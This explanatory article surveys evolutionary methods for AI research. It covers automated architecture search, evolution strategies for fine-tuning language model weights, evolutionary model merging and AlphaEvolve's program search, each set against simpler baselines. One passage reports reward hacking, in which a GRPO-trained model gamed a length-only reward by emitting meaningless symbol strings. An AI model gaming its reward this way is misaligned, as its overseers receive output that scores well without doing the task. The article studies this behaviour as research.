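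The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, lets short-range and long-range paths through the network work at the same time, whereas a standard router would make them compete. The other finalists also used adaptive routing. The designs mostly recombined known ideas. A language model classified the sources of the ideas in all 1,773 designs, tracing 51.7% to the knowledge base and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and the remaining 10.1% were original. Among the 105 successful designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original.

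People guided the search a good deal by choosing the problem, baseline, papers, benchmarks and fitness formula, and by picking the finalists. The language models did the work between those decisions, including writing and debugging the code.

There appears to be no independent replication. The group ran two smaller searches with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and progress was similar in both. This is evidence that the search process is reliable, but it doesn't retest the 0.97-point gain.

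### Training data and learning algorithms

To improve training data, ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning different categories of web text. It tried each set of rules on 500 documents, and a language model scored 50 of the cleaned documents against the originals. This search did not train any models. The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and compared them on 18 benchmarks. The average score was 40.17 with the original data, 44.13 with the cleaned data, and 42.42 with the best human-curated dataset in the comparison.

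Four multiple-choice benchmarks account for about 3.5 of the 3.96 points gained. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 46.1%, so the original model was barely better than guessing. The cleaned data may have taught the model more facts or helped it handle multiple-choice questions, but we can't tell which from the average.

For learning algorithms, the baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers each question several times and learns from how each answer compares with the group's average. Over 300 rounds, ASI-Evolve changed how GRPO assigns credit to answers and updates the model. One new algorithm compares each answer separately with every other answer, and randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on particular words.

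Ten algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, and ASI-Evolve reports significant gains for three of them at 14 billion. The best raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 20.0% to 31.7%, a gain of only three or four of its 30 problems. The increase on OlympiadBench, from 45.9% to 51.0%, is smaller but was measured on many more problems.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of ASI-Evolve only on a geometry problem that needs little compute, packing 26 circles into a square, with three runs per version. Without the knowledge base, the search started slowly but partly caught up later. Without the analysis stage, it started well and then stalled. The knowledge base for this problem included the best known score and advice on how an earlier system had reached it, so the early lead it gave shows the value of good hints but provides little evidence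 of how much the 100 papers helped the architecture search.

### A team of sixteen researchers

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter search of 80 rounds by a team of 16 agents, all based on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a profile from a different scientific field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes on its own experiments. All the agents could read a shared record of proposals and results.

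Selection acts on the researchers here, while the designs themselves are free to build on any earlier one. After each agent has had one turn, the program chooses the next by the score

A = r + c × √(log(T)/N)

where r is the agent's average reward, N is its number of turns, T is the total for the whole team, and c controls how much the program explores. Older turns count for less in all three quantities. An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the best one so far. The second term grows for agents that have had few turns, so the program doesn't keep choosing the early winners.

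The comparison was stricter than ASI-Evolve's in that every architecture had the same total training computation, so a design that used more computation per token trained on fewer tokens. Each design's training steps also had to take less than 1.2 times as long as those of the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

The search used networks with about 150 million parameters. Its best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to the baseline's. The added memory's contribution doesn't depend on what the network is currently looking up. At 1.3 billion parameters, the design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. The retrieval tests included real-world tasks, while the search had used only synthetic ones, so at least part of the improvement carried over to tasks that hadn't guided selection.

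Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the scientific profiles, progress stopped early. The search also found weaker designs without private notes or when every agent got the same number of turns. When the reward covered only language modelling, the improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests.

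## Evolving the weights of large language models

ASI-Evolve changed the structure of language models but still used gradient descent to set their weights. Evolutionary search can also change the weights directly. An evolution strategy tests slightly altered copies of one model and uses their scores to adjust the original. Evolutionary model merging combines the weights of already trained models.

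### One step of an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy makes N copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores the copies and moves the original weights x in the direction

g = (1/(N × s)) × (R1·e1 + R2·e2 + … + RN·eN)

Here e1 is the noise for the first copy, with one random number per weight, and R1 is that copy's score. The first copy has weights x + s·e1, where the noise scale s controls how far the copies are from the original.

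Take a model with a single weight and the score f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. The model starts at x = 0, the noise scale is 1, and the two perturbations are +1 and −1. The copies have weights 1 and −1 and score −4 and −16, so

g = (1/2) × [(−4 × 1) + (−16 × −1)] = 6

The true gradient, −2(x − 3), is also 6. If the model moves by 0.1 times the estimate, x becomes 0.6 and the score rises from −9 to −5.76.

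The estimate is exact here because the function is quadratic and the perturbations are a symmetric pair. With random noise, it is right only on average. A single copy with noise +1 would have given an estimate of −4, which has the wrong sign. Most versions therefore first subtract the copies' average score from each copy's score, so the model moves towards the noise in above-average copies and away from the noise in below-average ones.

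The program discards every copy, whereas in the searches described so far a good variant survives and has descendants. The copies don't have to beat the original for the step to improve the score. At x = 2.9, the same perturbations give copies at 3.9 and 1.9, which score −0.81 and −1.21, below the original's −0.01. But g is 0.2, again the true gradient, and the step to x = 2.92 improves the score to −0.0064.

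### Why billions of weights seemed out of reach

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The method achieved results comparable to those of reinforcement learning, but needed more training data. It suited large clusters because each machine could recreate the others' random changes to the weights from a seed, so the machines only had to exchange scores.

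The networks in this line of work had at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts the populations at 10,000 or more, although another paper gives 1,440 as the largest in the OpenAI study. Qiu, Gan and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, going from a million weights to a billion would require a million times as much exploration.

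### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues evolved every weight of seven Qwen and Llama models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. To save memory, their program stores the random seeds instead of the noise they generate. It adds the noise to the weights one layer at a time and subtracts it after the test. The program never computes a gradient through the network, so it needs little more memory than running the model does.

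The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The researchers compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points across the seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run.

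A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. This is an example of reward hacking, or objective hacking, in which a model scores well on the measured objective without doing what it was meant to measure. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour prevented this. Evolution strategies showed no such hacking, even without a penalty. Their reward also varied less across four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

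Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking because they improve the average score of many models with slightly different weights. An exploit that works only at one exact setting of the weights would therefore gain little, though one that still works after small changes to the weights would raise the average. Their results from one task with one model are weak evidence for the hypothesis.

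### Was the reinforcement learning baseline too weak?

The accuracy claim soon ran into trouble. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO. Two of their models had also appeared in the earlier study:

| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
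| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies reached nearly the same accuracy in both studies, but GRPO did far better in the second. Much of the original lead for evolution strategies was therefore probably due to a weak GRPO baseline. Across four tasks and both models, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points.

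Other comparisons have had mixed results. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks. Evolution strategies led GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on each task after 300 steps, but trailed it by almost 7 points on chemistry questions after 100 steps.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, matched the amount of computation and found a difference in kind. They measured both the accuracy of a single answer and the chance that at least one of 32 answers is right. On four mathematics tests, the average results were:

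| Method | One answer | Best of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO tends to concentrate on the kinds of answer that already work, which helps the first attempt but can make rarer correct answers less likely. In an easier setting, GRPO-trained models scored below the starting model on the 32-answer measure in most comparisons. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes et al., 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, though it comes from the same group as the original study. The broader coverage is useful when a program can check many answers and pick a correct one, but GRPO's advantage on the first attempt matters more for a chatbot that answers once.

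### EGGROLL

Each copy of a large model needs its own noise for billions of weights, and moving those numbers slows down the graphics processors. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduced this slowdown with EGGROLL, a method that builds the noise from much smaller matrices.

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, ordinary noise has m × n random numbers. EGGROLL instead draws a matrix A with m rows and r columns and a matrix B with n rows and r columns, and uses the noise

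E = (1/√r) × A·Bᵀ

The number r, called the rank, can be as low as 1. At rank 1, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million.

The larger saving comes when the copies run. If u is a layer's input, written as a row of numbers, its output is

u(M + sE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (s/√r) × (uB)Aᵀ

The first term uses the same matrix M for every copy, so a processor can calculate it for the whole population in one efficient operation. The second term differs between copies but takes little computation. At large population sizes, this made training more than a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies, and up to 91% as fast as just running the model.

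Rank-1 noise is restricted, since every row of E is a multiple of the same row. But the update adds up the noise from many copies, and with enough copies the sum can change the matrix in any direction. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that, under a local linear approximation, rank-1 noise raises the estimate's variance by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096. They also halved the number of evaluations per noise direction, which improved results in 11 of 14 training settings when both versions ran for the same time.

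Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter version, with the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL also did better on school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter version. RWKV suits EGGROLL because, unlike a standard Transformer, it doesn't keep a growing memory for each text. One processor could therefore generate 1,024 answers at once under EGGROLL, compared with 64 under GRPO. On Qwen Transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

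GRPO no longer fitted in memory when the model had 14 billion parameters. On mathematics competitions, EGGROLL raised that model's accuracy from 13% to 30% for AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% for AIME 2025, but only from 11% to 13% for HMMT 2025.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, which ordinary gradient descent handles poorly. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of similar dimensions trained by plain gradient descent. The run needed about 180 times as many processor-hours as the Transformer, so the method could make sense only where data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, or for networks that gradient descent can't train.

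### How can thirty copies be enough?

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies of the model with noise added to their weights at each step. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the original fell to zero, but the original kept improving. Smaller noise produced some copies better than the original, but training was slower because the differences between copies were harder to detect. Moving the original only towards the best copy also worked less well than combining all 30.

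Their model of the update divides it into a useful part along the gradient and a random part at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly near the current weights, the useful part has an expected length of α, the step size. The random part has a length of about

α × √((d − 1)/N)

where d is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The update is therefore a terrible estimate of the gradient, and the method can work only if most of that random movement hardly affects the score.

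*Hyper-ES* (2026) makes a similar calculation but concludes that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable at this scale, and that the search needs a smaller space. The training results above show that they can be effective, though they are unstable in some settings. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes some failures of small populations to the way programs rescale scores. A common method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. With two copies, this always gives +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 12 points or by a trivial amount, so a meaningless difference causes a full-sized step.

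Larger models may need smaller populations. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 on school mathematics. The smaller population's reward was 0.035 lower for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion.

One proposed reason that evolution strategies work on large language models is that good solutions are common near the pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly perturbed the weights of such models, kept the copies that did best on a task and combined their answers by voting. This was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies without repeated updates. However, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar or better results on most reasoning tasks from a frozen model. They added a random bias to its scores for each possible next token, then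 selected and voted in the same way. Like the headless chicken test for crossover, this control removes the supposed cause of the gains to see whether they remain. Varied answers from one model are enough to produce the gains from voting, so those gains don't show that better models lie nearby. The control doesn't explain the results of evolution strategies, which produce a single improved model that answers without a vote.

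### Forgetting earlier abilities

The random part of each update may not affect the task being trained, but it may change weights that other abilities depend on. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. It did not decline this way with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolved weights had moved about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as the GRPO weights had.

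Hoy and colleagues attribute the large distance to a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the squared distance from the starting weights grows as α²dT/N, where T is the number of steps and N is the number of copies. This formula very closely matched the movement they measured. It also explains why forgetting can continue after learning stops, since T keeps rising. Stopping earlier or using more copies should reduce the drift.

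They then trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row. With 300 steps per task, evolution strategies badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks. With 100 steps, that performance remained fairly stable, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO ended at 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

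Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the weights far causes forgetting. In their runs, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. For three of the four models, undoing more than 92% of the individual weight changes, smallest first, left performance on the training task about the same. Performance on most other tasks also held up. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

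This explanation is plausible but not settled. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task, so their MMLU result could have the same cause. None of these studies varied the size of the training set while keeping the number of steps fixed, which would test the explanation directly. The new results are also mixed. On five tasks outside training, the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell by about half a point on average with evolution strategies and rose by almost one point with GRPO.

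As of late 2026, evolution strategies are a workable way to fine-tune language models, with accuracy close to GRPO's and lower memory use. They can still take a lot of processor time, according to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026). How much a model forgets depends on the settings.

### Merging models from a common ancestor

Model merging combines models that already have different skills. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. This often works for models fine-tuned from the same base model but usually fails for models trained separately.

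Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can fail because of the competing conventions problem, which NEAT was designed to avoid. Separate training runs may not put matching units in the same order. Suppose one network has two hidden units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has them in the opposite order. After averaging, both units have the weights (0.5, 0.5), so the merged network treats its two inputs identically. If the layers differ in size, their weights can't be averaged directly.

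Fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange the units. In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, GRPO changed the weights by 0.05 to 0.1% of their overall size, and even evolution strategies changed them by only 2 to 4%. A unit that detects something in one descendant therefore usually detects the same thing in another. Hoy and colleagues tested this by mixing their GRPO and evolved models in different proportions. Accuracy changed smoothly with the proportions, and the mixtures often matched or beat both original models.

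Models that share a base model can still merge badly. If one model raised a weight and another lowered it, the changes offset each other when averaged. A plain average also gives every model the same influence in every layer, though a mathematics model may be more useful in some layers than in others.

### A Japanese mathematics model

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used evolution to choose the proportions in which to merge models. The team, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with a Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three descend from Mistral 7B.

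The search worked in two ways. The first mixed the models' weights, with separate proportions for different layers. With three models and one mixing weight per model in each of 32 layers, the search has to set only 96 numbers instead of 7 billion. This method used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which numbers to vary together. The second kept the weights inside each layer unchanged and searched for a sequence of layers from different models for the text to pass through. The resulting model can have more layers than its parents. The team also combined the two methods.

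These are results from a set of nine Japanese language tests, one of which consists of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 7 billion | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7 billion | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7 billion | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Mixed weights | 7 billion | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Mixed layers | 10 billion | 30.0 | 53.2 |
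| Both methods | 10 billion | 40.0 | 66.2 |
| Swallow 70B | 70 billion | 45.2 | 71.5 |

Mixing weights worked best. The merged model beat all its parents on mathematics and on the average of nine tests, and came close to Swallow, a Japanese model ten times its size. On a stricter mathematics test that also required reasoning in Japanese, it scored 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for its best parent. Mixing layers alone lowered the nine-test average below that of every parent, so a model can gain a skill this way but lose others.

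### M2N2: choosing where to split and whom to mate

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), also from Sakana AI, let evolution choose where the mixing proportions change within a model. In the first system, people fixed these boundaries. The new system, M2N2, keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. For each merge, it picks a split point and a mixing ratio, uses that ratio before the split, and reverses it afterwards. For example, a child's first 12 layers might be a mix of 80% parent A and 20% parent B, with the proportions swapped in the remaining layers. This resembles one-point crossover, except that it mixes the parents on both sides of the cut. Later merges can split the model elsewhere, so complicated mixtures build up gradually.

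M2N2 also protects unusual models by dividing the credit for each question among the models that solve it. Suppose there are four test questions, each worth one point. Models P and Q both solve the first three, and R solves only the fourth. P and Q split three points and get 1.5 each, while R gets a full point because no other model solves the fourth question. R's fitness is two thirds of P's, although its accuracy is only one third as high.

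The first parent is chosen mainly for its fitness, and the second for what it can do that the first can't. If P is the first parent, R is a better mate than Q, even though Q has the higher score, because R solves the question P misses and Q doesn't. Whether the child can solve all four questions depends on how well the weights combine.

The developers used M2N2 to merge language models and image generators. They also used it to evolve handwritten-digit classifiers from random starting weights, and got results similar to those of CMA-ES with less computation.

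### Is the search better than an average?

An evolved model that beats its parents doesn't prove that evolution helped, because a simple average of the same parents may beat them too. *Model soups* (2022), by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, shows how much the choice of models to average can matter. They fine-tuned many copies of one image model with different settings. The best single copy reached 80.4% on ImageNet, and an average of all the copies reached 80.0%. When they added a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out images didn't fall, the result reached 81.0%. That is a modest gain of one point over averaging all the copies, but the copies had all learned the same task. Models with different skills should benefit more from being combined in unequal proportions.

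Evolution may not be the most efficient way to find those proportions. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), evolutionary algorithms are the main method for this kind of search, but Bayesian optimisation can find merges of similar quality with far fewer evaluations, especially when only the proportions vary. The case for evolution is stronger when the search must also choose layers and their order.

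### Use by leading laboratories

None of the studies above describes a leading AI laboratory using evolution strategies or evolved merging to train a flagship language model. OpenAI's 2017 work was on games and simulated robots. Abdi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that current methods for adapting language models after pretraining all use gradients, and Hoy and colleagues call GRPO a standard part of that stage. But the laboratories publish few details about how they train their newest models, so they may be using evolutionary methods privately. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 does describe simple averaging of models from training runs with different data and settings.

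## AlphaEvolve and the comparison with simpler search

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, has improved Google's data centres and the training of its language models. As with evolved merges, a simpler method might do as well, such as asking a language model for a program many times and keeping the best one.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that needs two things from its user. One is a starting program, with markers around the parts that the search may change. The other is an evaluator that runs each program and returns one or more scores. The search repeats these steps:

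1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model writes edits to the parent. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator scores the child, starting with easy tests and moving on to harder ones only if the child does well.
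5. Promising children go into the database with their scores.

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved up to 20 lines and used millions of samples.

On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and starts from the best answer that earlier programs found. Early programs make large gains from a poor start, and later ones make small refinements. AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and beat it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

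### Islands and niches

AlphaEvolve's database preserves variety by combining ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best variant of each kind, and from island models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that can distinguish kinds of programs.

An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes the one used in Sakana AI's open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. All its islands start from the same program. Programs occasionally migrate between islands, but the best program on each island does not, which helps keep the islands different.

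Suppose the programs on two islands pack circles into a square. Those on the first island arrange the circles in a honeycomb pattern and soon score 2.5. Those on the second place the circles at random and adjust their positions numerically, which at first scores only 2.3. In a single population, descendants of the honeycomb programs would probably crowd out the numerical method, but a separate island gives it time to catch up.

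Within an island, ShinkaEvolve can choose parents by rank. A program with rank r, where 1 is the best, becomes the parent with probability

p = r^(−α) / (the sum of r^(−α) over all programs on the island)

α sets the selection pressure. With four programs and α = 1, their chances of being selected are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. With α = 2, they are 70%, 18%, 8% and 4%. Another option, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, favours programs that score well and have few children.

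ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid wasting evaluations on near-duplicates. Before it runs a new program, it measures how similar the code is to other programs on the island. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful.

### Faster training and fuller data centres

Training Gemini requires many matrix multiplications, which small programs called kernels carry out on Google's own chips. A kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size, scoring each candidate rule by its running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of the matrix shapes they had collected and tested the result on the other half.

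With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The rule changes only the tiling, so the kernel still computes the same product. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small example of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors.

Another search produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if most of its processors are idle. For each machine with room for a job, the evolved rule calculates

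score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine X has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine Y has 5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The job goes to X, which has the higher score and would still have room for a second job of the same size. Y would have 32 gigabytes of memory left but only one processor to use it. Measurements after Google introduced the rule showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

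AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future chip, although Google's standard design tools independently produced the same reduction. All these figures come from Google, and outsiders have no access to the systems they describe.

### The 2026 announcements

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its chips. On 9 July it became generally available to Google Cloud customers, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced. These are some of the gains in the two announcements:

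| Use | Reported gain | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra data written to storage | Google |
| Compiling software at Google | nearly 9% less storage needed | Google |
| Correcting DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Google |
| Training a model at Klarna, a payments company | speed doubled | Google and Klarna |
| Warehouse routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | Google and FM Logistic |

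The announcements compare AlphaEvolve only with whatever each organisation used before, not with another search method. Some of the customers' claims also need caution. A laboratory at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a model of human mortality from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but Gemini's training data probably included that literature.

Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, program database and prompt builder as parts of the service, but customers still have to provide the evaluator, which is an important part of the work.

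### AlphaEvolve without evolution

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and tested it on two tasks. The first was to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The second was the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch another of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the best known answer from 592 to 593.

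The version without evolution gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of its own better attempts. Another version left the background material out of the prompt. On the matrix task, the researchers also tried a small language model alone, a search that could change only one part of the program, and a version whose prompt instructions didn't evolve. Each of these changes made the results worse, averaged over three runs.

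The version without evolution is a rather weak baseline, though, because it had to edit the same starting program each time, and AlphaEvolve's starting programs are often very simple. A model that can write a complete program from scratch doesn't have this limitation.

### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared evolutionary systems with two simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program.

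The second, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with 20 independent programs. For each program in the next generation, it adds three programs from the previous generation to the prompt, together with their scores. It chooses these examples at random from the programs that ran successfully, without favoring high scores. After ten generations, it starts again from scratch.

Gideoni and colleagues first tried nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve instead. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. These are five of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published answers for reference:

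| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

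Across the nine problems, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won two against it, tied two and lost five. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts could easily change with more runs, but they are no evidence that its islands and selection rules were worth their complexity. The authors had little reason to favour the baselines, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the research there.

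None of the three methods came close to AlphaEvolve on the kissing number. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of evolution either.

On ten difficult optimisation tasks from programming contests, each method generated 50 programs per task. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time by editing small parts of a file, or may follow one poor direction for too long.

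### Scaffolds and machine-learning competitions

Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a scaffold for the AIME mathematics competition. The scaffold has a small model answer each question in three different styles, review each answer and then combine them, which takes seven calls. They reported that it did significantly better than majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and its most common answer is used.

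Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system called ADAS, and independent sampling on this task. They ran each search on the 2024 questions and tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, compared with about 5% for majority voting, and all of them scored below majority voting on the 2025 questions.

The scaffolds' scores fell further than majority voting's because of the winner's curse. Each scaffold had answered the 30 questions from 2024 only three times during the search, so the highest scores were partly luck. The 2025 questions may also have been harder, but that would affect majority voting too. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating the one from independent sampling. When they retested the best 20% of candidates before choosing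 a winner, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as majority voting over ten answers.

The last comparison was with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, on ten Kaggle competitions with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of them, while independent sampling beat it in only two. First attempts almost always produced errors, so both baselines also needed a step for the model to repair its code.

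### When earlier attempts help

Whether a search should build on earlier programs depends on how often the model can write a good one in a single attempt. Suppose a good solution needs four improvements, and each program the model writes has an independent 10% chance of containing each improvement. Independent sampling produces a program with all four once in 10,000 attempts on average. A search that finds the improvements one at a time and keeps each one needs about 40 attempts. But if the model can already write a complete solution in 5% of attempts, independent sampling needs only 20 on average.

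Gideoni and colleagues estimated how the chance of success grows with the budget. If c of n sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, and the budget pays for k programs, the chance that at least one of the k matches it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 matching programs among 2,000, a budget of 200 programs succeeds about 34% of the time and a budget of 1,000 about 94%. Independent sampling therefore keeps improving with a larger budget even though it learns nothing along the way.

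This may explain part of the disagreement with AlphaEvolve's ablations, which used the older Gemini 2.0 models. A stronger model can write more solutions in a single attempt, which makes a simple baseline harder to beat. The Kaggle results suggest that some tasks still need several steps, though they may not need islands or selection for high scores.

### Choosing what to search

How people set up a search can affect its result more than the search method does. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by choosing the coefficients of a four-term formula. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, the three other methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from the four-term formula.

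By contrast, limiting each circle's radius to 0.1 lowered the results. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached a sum of radii of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 for the best unrestricted packings. A better search algorithm can't improve on the best result a formulation allows.

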